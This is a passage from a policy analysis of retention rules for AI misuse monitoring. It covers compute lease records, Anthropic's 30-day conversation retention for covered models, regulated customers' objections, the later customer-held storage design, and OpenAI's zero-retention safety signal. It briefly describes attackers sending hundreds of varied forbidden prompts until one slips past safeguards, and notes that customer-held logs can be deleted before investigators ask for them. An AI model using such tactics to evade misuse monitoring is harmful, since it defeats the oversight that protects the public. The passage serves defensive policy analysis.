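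Stolen lease records would expose less about private lives, but a spy or competitor could still use them to learn that a company had just rented thousands of AI chips, and an attacker could get a list of the network addresses its machines had used. The identity files that Egan and Heim propose would do more damage if stolen, because they would include directors' home addresses and ID numbers.

A provider can reduce the harm from a breach by storing account numbers in the lease record and names in a separate system with its own keys. A thief who copied only the lease record would get numbers without names, while an investigator with a legal demand would need just one extra lookup. Szpunar's condition for general retention is based on a similar idea. Separate storage wouldn't protect against an intruder or employee with access to both systems.

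### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and replies for its strongest models on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many business customers had been using Claude models under zero data retention, and Anthropic said those who wanted to keep it could use older models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

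Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. If the company discards each prompt after checking it, it may never notice the pattern.

Anthropic had already adopted several of the limits described above. By default, none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could look at flagged material, and a tamper-proof log recorded every time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged them or the law required the company to keep them.

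Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that firms generally understood the safety argument, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. To add another company that stored sensitive data, they had to notify their own customers and change contracts. Some must also follow strict rules about who may see confidential legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports.

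On September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a change that would let customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would still scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but would send any warnings to the customer's staff for review. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use two of the covered models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero retention.

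The public beta had begun by November 25. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the warnings contain no prompts or replies, and customers pay for the storage.

Anthropic doesn't say how many customers refused the 30-day rule or took their business elsewhere. It also had a commercial reason to change course, since on August 19 OpenAI had announced a preview of its own misuse detection for customers with zero retention (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Large, regulated customers had enough influence to change the policy, but it's unclear how much of the change was due to their objections and how much to competition.

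It is also weak evidence of how customers would react to lease records, which reveal far less than conversations with an AI model. A law firm's prompts may include a client's confession, while its lease record would show only that the firm rented a machine for 35 minutes. Opposition to lease records would probably be much weaker.

When customers store their own conversations, a customer who misuses the model also holds the evidence. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can set their own retention policies, so the conversations may be deleted before investigators ask for them. OpenAI's design keeps a little more outside the customer's control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems would send a narrowly defined safety signal, apparently to OpenAI itself, without exposing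 the conversation.

For the same reason, a provider can't solve the privacy problem by handing lease records to customers. But a bank that won't let Anthropic keep its conversations already accepts that its cloud provider knows which machines it rents.
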